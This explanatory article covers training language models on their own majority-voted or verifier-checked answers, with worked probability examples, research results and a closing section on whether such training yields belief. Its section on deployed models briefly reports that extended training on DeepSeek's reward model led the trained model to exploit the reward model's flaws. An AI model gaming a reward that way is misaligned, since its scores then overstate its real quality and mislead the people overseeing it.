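# Training a Language Model on Its Own Voted or Verified Answers, and Whether They Become Its Beliefs

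## Single answers, voted answers and verified answers

Self-training on selected answers is a family of methods for improving a large language model with its own output. A developer runs the model many times on the same question, selects either the most common answer or one that passes a checker, and then trains the model further on the selected answers. Afterwards, the model tends to give in a single run the answer that previously required the whole procedure. This raises the philosophical question of whether the retrained model has come to believe those answers, already believed them in a weaker form, or has only picked up a habit of giving them. The question matters to a proposal for building safe AI in which many copies of a model work together and their joint output is used to train the next model.

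### What one run of a model produces

Given any text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce a response, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. *AdaptThink* (2025), a paper on when models should reason at length, describes a response as a sample from the distribution that the model defines for that prompt. Running the same prompt again draws another sample, which may give a different answer.

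Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, write such a response as a pair (r, a), where r is the reasoning path and a the final answer. Different paths can end in the same answer, so the probability of a final answer on a prompt x is a sum over all the paths that lead to it:

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

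*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses the same sum and distinguishes it from the probability the model assigns to the answer when it writes no reasoning first. Here, "single-sample behavior" means the distribution defined by the sum, which gives the probability that one run on the prompt ends in each possible answer.

Nobody can compute the sum directly because there are far too many possible paths, but sampling can estimate it. If 37 of 100 runs end in the same answer, that answer's probability is roughly 0.37, and more runs make the estimate more precise. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes voting as a Monte Carlo estimate of the model's answer distribution.

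The distribution of a model's answers also depends on the sampling settings, above all the temperature, which controls how far sampling departs from the most likely tokens. In their experiments on mathematics problems, raising the temperature made single samples less accurate but improved the accuracy of the vote over a very large number of samples, with the best result often near a temperature of 1. A model's answer distribution is therefore defined only for a fixed prompt and fixed settings.

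### A worked example

If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a question's three possible answers, A, B and C, a single run has a 50% chance of giving A.

If we now run the model 100 times and return the most frequent answer, A gets 50 votes on average, B 30 and C 20. A's lead over B has a mean of 20 votes and a standard deviation of √(100 × (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2²)), or about 8.7. The mean lead is therefore 2.3 standard deviations above zero, and by the normal approximation A wins about 99% of the time. C almost never wins. Li and colleagues use a similar approximation to judge whether the leader in a sample is the model's most probable answer, but they treat the two vote counts as independent. Here that would give 99.8%, which is a little too high, because each run votes for only one answer and so more votes for A tend to mean fewer for B.

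Votes with few samples are much less decisive. With five samples, A wins only about 61% of the time if a coin toss settles ties. Taubenfeld and colleagues give a comparable case with two possible answers, in which a model that is right on 60% of its runs needs 40 samples before its vote is right 90% of the time.

The majority answer is the one that the most samples give, even if fewer than half give it, and its vote share is the fraction of samples that give it. Strictly, this is a plurality, so a correct answer with a vote share of 20% can win if the wrong samples are scattered over many different answers.

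### Voting as a way to get better answers

Voting over sampled reasoning goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The usual method at the time was greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so follows a single path, which may not end in the most likely answer. One of the paper's examples asks how far apart two stops are on a 60-mile bicycle trip, if the first comes after 20 miles and the second comes 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a large Google model, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Sampled paths from the same model reached the correct answer, 25, in two different ways.

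Wang and colleagues guessed that correct lines of reasoning would tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes would lead to different ones. They sampled 40 responses to each question and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, this raised accuracy over greedy decoding from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM-540B and from 60.1% to 78.0% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. The method needed no human labels or training. Weighting each vote by the model's own probability for the response, adjusted for length, did no better (74.1% for PaLM-540B), because the model assigned its responses similar probabilities. Accuracy was also higher when the winning answer had a larger share of the votes.

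These figures are historical, and strong models now have little left to gain on tests of this kind. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, and accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.6% with 15. The study was small, and it used a second model to pick the most consistent answer, whereas Wang and colleagues counted votes. There is still room to gain on harder problems. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 questions from recent mathematics contests, and the vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time.

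### Verifiers

A verifier is anything outside the sampling process that accepts or rejects an answer. It may be an answer key, a unit test, a proof checker or a second model trained to grade answers. The pass rate is the probability that the verifier accepts a single sampled answer.

Suppose B is the correct answer in the example, and a reliable verifier accepts only B. The pass rate is then 0.3. A system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer will return B, and the chance that it does so within ten tries is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The same model therefore produces A almost every time under a vote and B almost every time under a verifier.

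A less reliable verifier filters out fewer wrong answers. If it always accepts B but also accepts A one time in ten, then A makes up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%, of the accepted answers. A's share is this large because the model produces A so often. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that sound verifiers exist in only a few domains, such as formal proof or numerical problems with a known answer, and that elsewhere the available checks test for a stand-in for correctness, which a wrong answer can pass. Even a program that passes every test in a finite suite can be wrong.

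A verifier also cannot pick an answer that no sample contains. On Ma and Zhang's contest problems, the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in 87.7% of cases, so even a perfect verifier could not have scored higher with those samples. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present only 43% of the time. Ma and Zhang also tried replacing the vote when new evidence disagreed with it. Eight more rounds of reasoning by the same model seldom changed the result. Executing eight programs written by the model worked somewhat better. When at least six programs had to agree on a different answer to replace the vote, they corrected 2.6 wrong votes per hundred cases and overturned no correct ones. An executed program is only a partial verifier, because it can run without error and still solve the wrong problem.

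### When voting makes answers worse

A vote finds the model's most probable answer, which may be false. Bay and Yearick prove that the vote converges on this answer as the number of samples n grows, so its accuracy falls to zero on a question where the answer is wrong. The chance that at least one sample is right still rises to one, since it equals 1 − (1 − p)^n for a correct answer of probability p. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a bound on how fast the vote's accuracy falls. If B is correct in the running example, the bound implies that a vote over 100 samples returns B less than 8% of the time (the normal approximation gives about 1%), and a vote over 1,000 samples less than once in ten billion.

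The gap is large on real problems too. Bay and Yearick analyzed 256 responses to each MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. About 27% of single samples were correct. Voting accuracy leveled off at 45% after about 64 samples, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct response among the 256. More than half of the problems that the vote got right were ones the model answered correctly in fewer than half of its samples. On those problems, the wrong answers were spread out enough that the correct answer was still the most common.

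*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured on how many questions voting lowers expected accuracy, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models without special training in reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times. A 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna had predicted in advance, based on 47 of the questions, that voting would do worse on at least a third of the other 151. It did worse on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

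Average accuracy nevertheless rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few large gains outweighed many small losses. The running example shows how a gain can be larger than a loss. If B is correct, voting lowers accuracy on the question from 30% to about 1%, a loss of 29 points. If A is correct, voting raises it from 50% to 99%, a gain of 49 points. A question can lose at most the correct answer's share of single samples, which is below one half whenever another answer is more common. If the correct answer leads narrowly among four options, its share can be just above one quarter, so the question can gain almost 75 points. In Bahuguna's data, the worst losses were 47 and 46 points and the best gains were 66 and 70.

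The rate of harm may not hold in other settings, since the study covers one deliberately difficult test. Llama's high rate is not very surprising, because its single answers were barely better than guessing among four options. The effect of voting also depends on difficulty in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which sorts questions by single-sample accuracy and finds that voting helps on the easy ones and is neutral or harmful on the hard ones.

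Bahuguna could not test reasoning models, which either reached their output limit before answering or were unavailable. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, partly fills this gap by testing Qwen3, a model family whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off without changing the weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match, which makes a wrong answer harder to outvote. On MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model. But reasoning also left fewer questions for a vote to get wrong. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over five tests and two model sizes. The two effects roughly canceled.

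A vote can also fail because it uses too few samples. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared greedy answers with votes over five samples, using models of a billion parameters or fewer from two families. The vote replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of prompts, depending on the model and the test. In 80% to 90% of these cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. More samples would correct some of these votes, but only where the correct answer is the model's most probable one.

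### What the system holds and what the model does

In the example, the model gives A half the time, but the system made up of the model, the sampler and a vote over 100 samples gives A about 99% of the time. A system-level belief is the answer that such a system is committed to, regardless of any single sample. The term is a convenience and implies nothing about whether the model believes anything. Indeed, the voting system is committed to A and the system with the verifier to B, though both contain the same model.

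Running a model 100 times for every question takes a lot of compute. In 2022, Wang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning the model on voted answers so that a single run would do better. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to give in one run the outputs of a slower or larger process. That process is usually a bigger model, but here it is many runs of the model itself. The training moves the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 toward 1, 0 and 0.

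Suppose the training succeeds completely, and the model now gives A on every run. Does it believe A? Its single-sample behavior on this prompt has changed. It may also have acquired a disposition, a standing tendency to answer and act in a certain way across prompts and situations, so that it relies on A when someone words the question differently or when a plan depends on the answer. Or the change may be limited to the wording it was trained on. The vote supplied no new evidence about the question, and A may be false.

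## How selected answers are turned into training data

Methods for training a model on selected answers all sample answers from the model, select some and fine-tune the model on them. The retrained model can then supply the answers for another round. The selector may be a search algorithm, an answer key, a vote or a debate between copies of the model. Most of the founding experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used models far weaker than current ones, so the comparisons within each experiment matter more today than the scores.

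### Expert iteration

An early version of the loop comes from board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) taught a program to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and each tries to connect two opposite sides. In their method, called expert iteration, the "expert" is a slow tree search that simulates 10,000 continuations of the game before picking a move, and the "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead.

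In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions, and the expert searches for a good move in each one. A new apprentice then learns to predict the expert's choices. In the next round, the expert uses this apprentice to choose which moves to explore, which makes the expert stronger.

The apprentice can learn from the expert in two ways. It can learn only the chosen move a*, with the loss −log π(a* | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives move a in position s. Or it can learn the proportions in which the search explored all the moves, with the loss

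−Σ_a [n(s, a) / n(s)] · log π(a | s)

where n(s, a) counts the simulations that tried move a and n(s) counts all of them. Both networks predicted the expert's move about equally well, but the one trained on proportions was 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57% of games. Its loss penalizes a confusion between two nearly equal moves less than a confusion between a good move and a bad one.

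Training a language model on all of its plain samples, in the proportions it produced them, would leave it unchanged apart from noise, because those proportions estimate the distribution the model already has. Copying proportions can help with tree search because the search has already shifted its simulations toward the better moves. Samples that come straight from the model have had no such shift, so only selecting among them can improve it.

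After further training, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate, so a single pass through the network roughly matched 10,000 simulations. A search guided by the network beat the unguided search in 97% of games, while an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The final program beat MoHex 1.0, a version of a champion Hex program, in 75.3% of games when both ran the same number of search iterations. DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, its Go program.

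In Hex, the expert is a search that simulates games, and each game ends in a win or a loss under the rules. The search therefore brings in information from outside the network, which a vote can't do. In this respect it resembles a verifier.

### Keeping the answers that match a key

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to written reasoning. The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of questions with known answers but no worked solutions. They prompted the model with a few worked examples to show it how to reason, and it wrote one solution to each question by greedy decoding. They kept the solutions that ended in the correct answer and fine-tuned the original model on them. The fine-tuned model then attempted the questions again to produce a new training set, and the researchers repeated the process until accuracy stopped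 rising. Each round restarted from the original model to limit overfitting.

STaR raised the model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 36.6% to 68.8%. Fine-tuning the same model to give the correct answers without reasoning reached 60.0%, even though it used every training question and STaR used about 70% of them.

### What the training aims at

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes the response y, including the reasoning, to the question x. If the developer discards every rejected response, the remaining ones follow the distribution

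q(y | x) = π(y | x) · 1[y accepted] / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π(y | x) · 1[y accepted]

where 1[y accepted] equals 1 for an accepted response and 0 for any other. Z(x) is the pass rate. When a vote does the selecting, a response counts as accepted if it ends in the majority answer, and Z(x) is the probability of that answer.

Suppose the model answers A, B or C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and B is correct. If one line of reasoning leads to B with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.1, the pass rate is 0.3 and the target gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Filtering removes responses with wrong answers but keeps the relative probabilities of the accepted ones. It adds no response the model could not already produce.

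Fine-tuning on the accepted responses moves the model's distribution π toward q by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ π). This is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. At the start of training, it equals −log Z(x), which is 1.20 if the selector accepts B and 0.69 if it accepts A. No distribution that gives only accepted responses is closer to the initial model than q by this measure. Voting therefore selects the answer that requires the smallest change to the model, while a verifier may accept one that requires a larger change.

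The same training is closely related to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. If an accepted response earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the expected reward J on a question is simply the pass rate. Its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters raise it fastest, is

∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) · 1[y accepted] · ∇log π(y | x)

The fine-tuning objective is Σ_y q(y | x) · log π(y | x), with q held fixed. At the parameters that produced the samples, its gradient is

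Σ_y q(y | x) · ∇log π(y | x) = ∇J / Z(x)

The first step of fine-tuning on accepted samples is therefore a policy-gradient step, the basic update of reinforcement learning, rescaled by the pass rate. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out this connection for STaR. The equivalence is exact only for the first step, because after that the samples come from an older version of the model.

Rescaling by 1/Z(x) affects how much weight each question gets. If every question contributes the same number of accepted responses, the factor remains, and hard questions get more weight than under plain reinforcement learning. If the developer keeps every accepted response, easy questions contribute more of them, which cancels the factor.

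Training also lowers the probability of wrong answers that never appear in the data, because the probabilities must add up to one. If the model had one adjustable score for each answer and converted the scores into probabilities with softmax, the gradient for an accepted B would be +0.21 on B's score, −0.15 on A's and −0.06 on C's.

When the verifier accepts no sample, the sum has no terms and the question has no effect on the model. This happens often on hard questions. With a pass rate of 1%, all 32 samples will be wrong about 72% of the time. Voting, by contrast, always produces a target because some answer has to win, so a question the model never answers correctly still trains it toward a wrong answer.

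### Showing the model the answer

Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop eventually stopped solving new training questions, because the model got no training signal from the questions it failed. To address this, they added a step called "rationalization". When the model got a question wrong, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as if it had found the answer unaided.

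In one example, the question asks where to put grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model only has to explain why. It samples its reasoning r from P(r | x, a), where x is the question and a is the correct answer, instead of from P(r | x).

In two-digit addition, a single round of training with rationalization raised accuracy from less than 1% to 32%. On CommonsenseQA, rationalization raised the final score from 68.8% to 72.5%, almost equal to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. It made little difference on the GSM8K word problems, where accuracy was 10.1% without it and 10.7% with it.

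Justifying a known answer, called rationalization, is easier than finding the answer, but the justification may be poor. In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that rationalization produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, and they left it out of their method.

Faulty reasoning can enter the training data without hints too, because an answer key checks only the final answer. A random guess among five options is right one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues found solutions that merely stated that the answer must have the property in the question, asserted that one option had it, and chose that option. Even so, in a small test with 20 crowdworkers, raters were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's reasoning above the untrained model's on questions that both had answered correctly.

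### Sampling many solutions to each question

STaR used one greedy solution per question. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling at higher temperatures, but this produced more solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and it made the trained model worse. Later work with stronger models had more success with sampling.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues called their version rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023). They first trained Meta's LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, then sampled 100 solutions to each training question. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or wrong arithmetic and kept only one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then trained the original LLaMA models on the remaining solutions and the human-written ones. The table compares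 greedy answers and votes over 100 samples, with and without the added data, on held-out test questions.

| Model | Greedy accuracy, before → after | Vote accuracy, before → after | Correct solutions per 100 samples | Distinct correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% → 41.7% | 48.7% → 52.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6% → 47.5% | 55.4% → 58.7% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% → 49.1% | 55.2% → 59.9% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
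| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0% → 54.8% | 61.7% → 65.4% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% → 54.5% | not reported | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model, with 33B parameters, gained nothing even though it produced the most correct solutions. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to overfitting on the training questions, which made the model repeat the same solutions, so few distinct ones remained after filtering. For the other models, keeping the duplicates gave similar accuracy but took more compute. Pooling distinct solutions from several models raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy to 49.3%, but most of those solutions came from other models.

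Singh and colleagues repeated the loop over several rounds with Google's PaLM 2 models and called the method ReST-EM. They derived the filtered target q from expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities (here, correct solutions) and refitting a model to the estimates. In each round, they sampled 32 solutions to every problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 programs for every problem in APPS, a coding test. They checked the mathematics against an answer key and the programs with unit tests. They kept at most ten solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data, and they started each round's fine-tuning from the base model.

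Test accuracy rose by about six points on both tasks. Repeated rounds helped in mathematics, where the larger model reached 41.9% in the third round. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so the improved model must have supplied better training data than the original one. On APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy while training accuracy kept rising, which suggests that the model had overfitted a small set of problems. On another coding test, models restarted from the base model did much better than models trained further from the previous round.

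Voting remained useful after training. With 64 samples per question, the larger PaLM 2 model's voting accuracy on MATH rose from 44.0% before training to 48.8% after. The model also became more likely to produce at least one correct solution in a fixed number of samples, and this improvement was usually largest for a single sample.

In a further test, Singh and colleagues trained on either one model-written or one human-written solution for each of the same 5,000 or so questions. The model-written solutions gave better results. The researchers suggest this may be because these solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway. If so, self-training helps partly by making correct answers easier to learn, not only by adding more of them.

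### Training on the majority answer

All of these methods need a source of correct answers. Zelikman and colleagues suggested that a majority vote might replace the answer key. Huang, Gu and colleagues tested the idea later that year in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), using PaLM-540B, which had also been used in the original voting experiments. An answer chosen this way is a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although no outside source has confirmed it.

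"Large Language Models Can Self-Improve" describes sampling 32 responses to each training question, finding the most common answer and keeping every response that reached it as training data. In one example, the question is how much a restaurant meal costs with a $10 appetizer, four $20 entrees and a 20% tip. Two of the responses shown add the tip to the full $90 and reach $108. A third applies the tip only to the entrees and leaves out the appetizer, reaching $96. The majority vote keeps the two $108 responses and drops the third, without using a correct-answer label.

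The vote is sometimes wrong, so the training data contain some wrong answers. On GSM8K, as in the original voting experiments, answers with a larger vote share were more likely to be correct. They also supplied more training data, because the method kept every response that agreed with the majority. A question with a 90% vote share supplied about 29 responses, and one with a 30% share only about 10. This limited the damage by giving less weight to answers with low vote shares, without an explicit rule to exclude them.

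The researchers turned each response into four training examples. Some had the full reasoning as the target output and others only the final answer, with or without worked examples in the prompt. On the GSM8K test questions, the accuracy of single answers given with reasoning rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost the 74.4% that the original model had reached by voting among its answers. With voting, the trained model reached 82.1%. The abstract gives the improvement as 74.4% to 82.1%, which compares voted answers before and after training, but single answers improved by more than twice as much.

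These were new questions, so the model had not simply memorized the winning answers. After training on a mixture of six tasks, it also improved on six others, by one to about ten points. The gains were largest on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, which resembled part of the training data. Accuracy on GSM8K without written reasoning also rose, from 17.9% to 32.2%. When the training examples contained only final answers, accuracy with written reasoning reached just 61.6%, so most of the gain depended on training on the reasoning that led to the winning answers.

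The best temperature for voting also rose from 0.7 to 1.2 after training, which Huang and colleagues took as a sign that the model's outputs had become less varied. Voting over five samples from the trained model was more accurate than voting over 32 from the original.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifier or a vote

The methods so far work offline, meaning that the developer collects a large set of samples and trains on it before sampling again. Reinforcement learning usually works online, with fresh samples after every few updates. Singh and colleagues chose fixed rounds because continual sampling from a large model takes a lot of compute. But Anthony and colleagues found in their Hex experiments that frequent small rounds, which reused earlier data, worked much better than a few large ones, because each improvement in the apprentice reached the expert sooner.

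Online training later became the standard way to build reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek turned a base model into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning. One reward came from a verifier, which compared final answers with an answer key or ran the model's programs on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, was for following a fixed layout. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

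DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same question and scores each one against the others. If response i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. In a group of 16 with one correct response, that response has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one has −0.26. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, and the question again contributes nothing to training.

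On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, R1-Zero's single-sample accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A vote raised it further, to 86.7%.

Replacing the verifier with a vote takes only a new definition of the reward. If a_i is the final answer of response i and â is the most common answer in the group, then

r_i = 1 if a_i = â, and 0 otherwise

*Semantic Voting* (2025) traces this reward to TTRL (Zuo et al., 2025) and notes that it suits only tasks where a program can tell whether two answers match. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains eight As, five Bs and three Cs. The vote gives each A an advantage of +1 and every other response −1, which pushes the model toward A. A verifier that accepts only B would instead give each B about +1.48 and every other response about −0.67, which would push the model toward B.

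Online training also lets the pseudo-label change, because each new group of answers gets a new vote. But in practice, every update makes the leading answer more common and harder to replace, so a wrong answer's early lead can grow.

### Using the answers that lose

Fine-tuning on winners ignores the rejected responses. Preference training uses them by pairing a winner w with a loser l. Its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

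−log σ( β · [ log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)) ] )

where π₀ is the model before this training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from π₀. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser.

According to *Semantic Voting*, a 2024 method called ScPO applies DPO to the most-voted and least-voted answers. In the running example, it would train the model to prefer A to C. If B is correct, both answers in the pair are wrong, and the pair provides no direct information about B.

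DPO also rewards only the gap between the two responses' probabilities, so the winner's can fall as long as the loser's falls faster. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it changed the loss partly to prevent this. Imitation raises the winner's probability directly, so it avoids this problem.

*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) joins wrong attempts, a prompt to reflect and a correct solution into one training example, to train the model to recover from mistakes. Training on these examples gave better results on several mathematics tests than training on correct solutions alone, especially on hard problems.

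### On-policy self-distillation

A reward for the final answer gives the model little information about which step of a long response went wrong. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation to provide guidance on every token. The same model acts as both "student" and "teacher". The student is given only the question and writes a response. The teacher is also given a correct solution, and it computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

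*VASPO* (2026) writes the loss as

L = E[ (1/T) · Σ_t D( π_teacher(· | h_t, z) ‖ π_student(· | h_t) ) ]

where h_t is the question and the part of the response written before token t, z is the solution, T is the length of the response and D measures the difference between two distributions. The average runs over questions and over responses that the student itself has sampled. Only the student's side changes in an update.

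In the restaurant problem, suppose the student has just written that the tip is 20% of some amount, and is equally likely to continue with $80 or $90. With the solution in its prompt, the same model might give $90 a probability of 95%. The student then learns at the point where the mistake occurs, even if none of its responses reached the right total. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method relies on a model being able to judge a continuation with extra information better than it can produce one without it.

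Rationalization relies on a similar ability, but it has the model write the whole solution with the hint in view. Because the model writes without the hint here, the training covers mistakes that it actually makes. The approach can also supplement a verifier. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that uses the ordinary reward minus a penalty for differing from the teacher.

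Giving the teacher extra information can have drawbacks. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that problem-specific hints may not help a student that has to work without them, and that this training can make reasoning models check and correct themselves less. The teacher already has the answer, so there is little need for it to check.

Two papers from August 2026 describe methods that don't need an outside solution. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, the teacher sees a response that agrees with the majority, and the model is trained only on responses that disagree. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* also uses no labels or verifiers, and draws its training signal from both majority and minority responses. In the running example, the first method would leave the A responses alone and train the B and C responses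 toward A, whether or not A is correct.

Even so, *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* reports a higher average score across five tests with voted solutions than with correct ones. The advantage appeared at two model sizes when the models answered without extended reasoning, and disappeared when they used it. The two versions differ in both the source of the solution and the choice of responses to train on, so the comparison does not prove that voted solutions are better for training than correct ones. The paper limits its claim to models whose voted answers are good but that still have room to improve.

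### Use in deployed models

Developers have used rejection sampling in released models since at least 2023, but they usually select answers with a verifier or a trained grader. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model. Up to the fourth, Meta's only reinforcement method was to sample several responses to a prompt, choose the best with a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) and fine-tune on it. After that, Meta added PPO, an online reinforcement-learning algorithm. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, produced the samples, and the smaller models learned from its answers. For Llama 3, Meta still selected answers with a reward model, then trained with DPO, which needed less compute than PPO and performed better.

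*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, reports that the method produced minimal gains for the compute used. It also reports that a strong judge was vital and that publicly available models often had trouble picking the best response.

DeepSeek used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. The company first fine-tuned its base model on a small set of readable reasoning examples and trained it with reinforcement learning. It then collected about 600,000 reasoning responses from that model, keeping only correct ones, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). It added about 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks, fine-tuned on the combined set and ran a final stage of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's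 MiMo 7B followed a similar recipe.

According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the fine-tuning started again from the base model, not from the model that had written the responses. STaR and ReST-EM restart in the same way, and Meta's smaller models learned from a larger one. "Training a model on its own answers" is therefore often a loose description. The model trained on the answers may share only its early training with the model that wrote them, or may be a different model.

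DeepSeek could not check answers to open-ended requests against a key, so it trained a reward model for helpfulness on pairs of responses. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order. DeepSeek averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs with a clear difference. The reward therefore depended partly on a model's repeated judgments, much as a vote depends on repeated answers. DeepSeek used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use led the model being trained to exploit flaws in the reward model.

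*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (July 2026), a report on a model that processes images and text for physical tasks, describes a pipeline that combines both kinds of selection. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, the developers sample four responses to each question. They discard responses that fail the verifier and favor questions on which the remaining ones agree, to reduce lucky guesses. They then retrain from a clean checkpoint. Agreement cannot restore an answer that the verifier has rejected, but favoring it may leave out hard questions that the model solves only occasionally.

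## The view that the model comes to hold the answer itself

In the running example, a model gave A on half of its runs until training on its voted answers led it to give A almost every time. The simplest description is that the model now believes A and previously did not. Two well-known philosophical accounts of belief support this description because they define belief by what the believer tends to do. Neither requires a belief to come from new evidence or any other particular source.

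### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2002) argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will go to the fridge when a guest asks for a beer, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if the shelf is empty. The first disposition is behavioral, the second cognitive, and the third phenomenal, meaning that it involves conscious experience.

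The main rival account, representationalism, holds that a person believes something when a mental representation with that content plays the right causal role in their thinking. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that this account assumes too much about how minds are built. To show that a language model believes A, a representationalist would have to find A represented inside the network, while a dispositionalist can study how the model behaves.

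A person may have only some of the dispositions that make up a belief, or have them only to some degree. Schwitzgebel calls these "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) gives the example of someone who sincerely asserts that all races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. This person judges that the races are equal when they say so, but their standing belief is in-between.

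The untrained model in the example is a similar in-between believer. It may reason its way to A on one run and state it without hedging, then do the same for B on the next. This differs from being 50% sure of A, since a person who is 50% sure would normally express doubt every time. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time from dispositional ones, and discusses describing AI systems by their credences, or degrees of belief. Whether the frequency of an answer measures a model's credence is disputed.

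After training, the model gives A on nearly every run, which is one important disposition that belief requires. To fully believe A, the model would also need to give A when someone rewords the question, draw the consequences of A, and rely on A when planning. Researchers can therefore test the view that the model believes A by checking whether it is coherent in these ways.

On this account, the model can believe A even if A is false, since people have plenty of false beliefs. It can also believe A even though the vote supplied no new evidence. Suppose an accountant adds up a long column of figures five times, gets the same total three times, and uses that total from then on. The accountant has consulted nothing new but clearly believes the total. The lack of new evidence may affect whether the belief is justified, but the accountant still holds it. Unlike the accountant, who remembers the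 checking, a model trained on the winning answers may have no record of how close the vote was.

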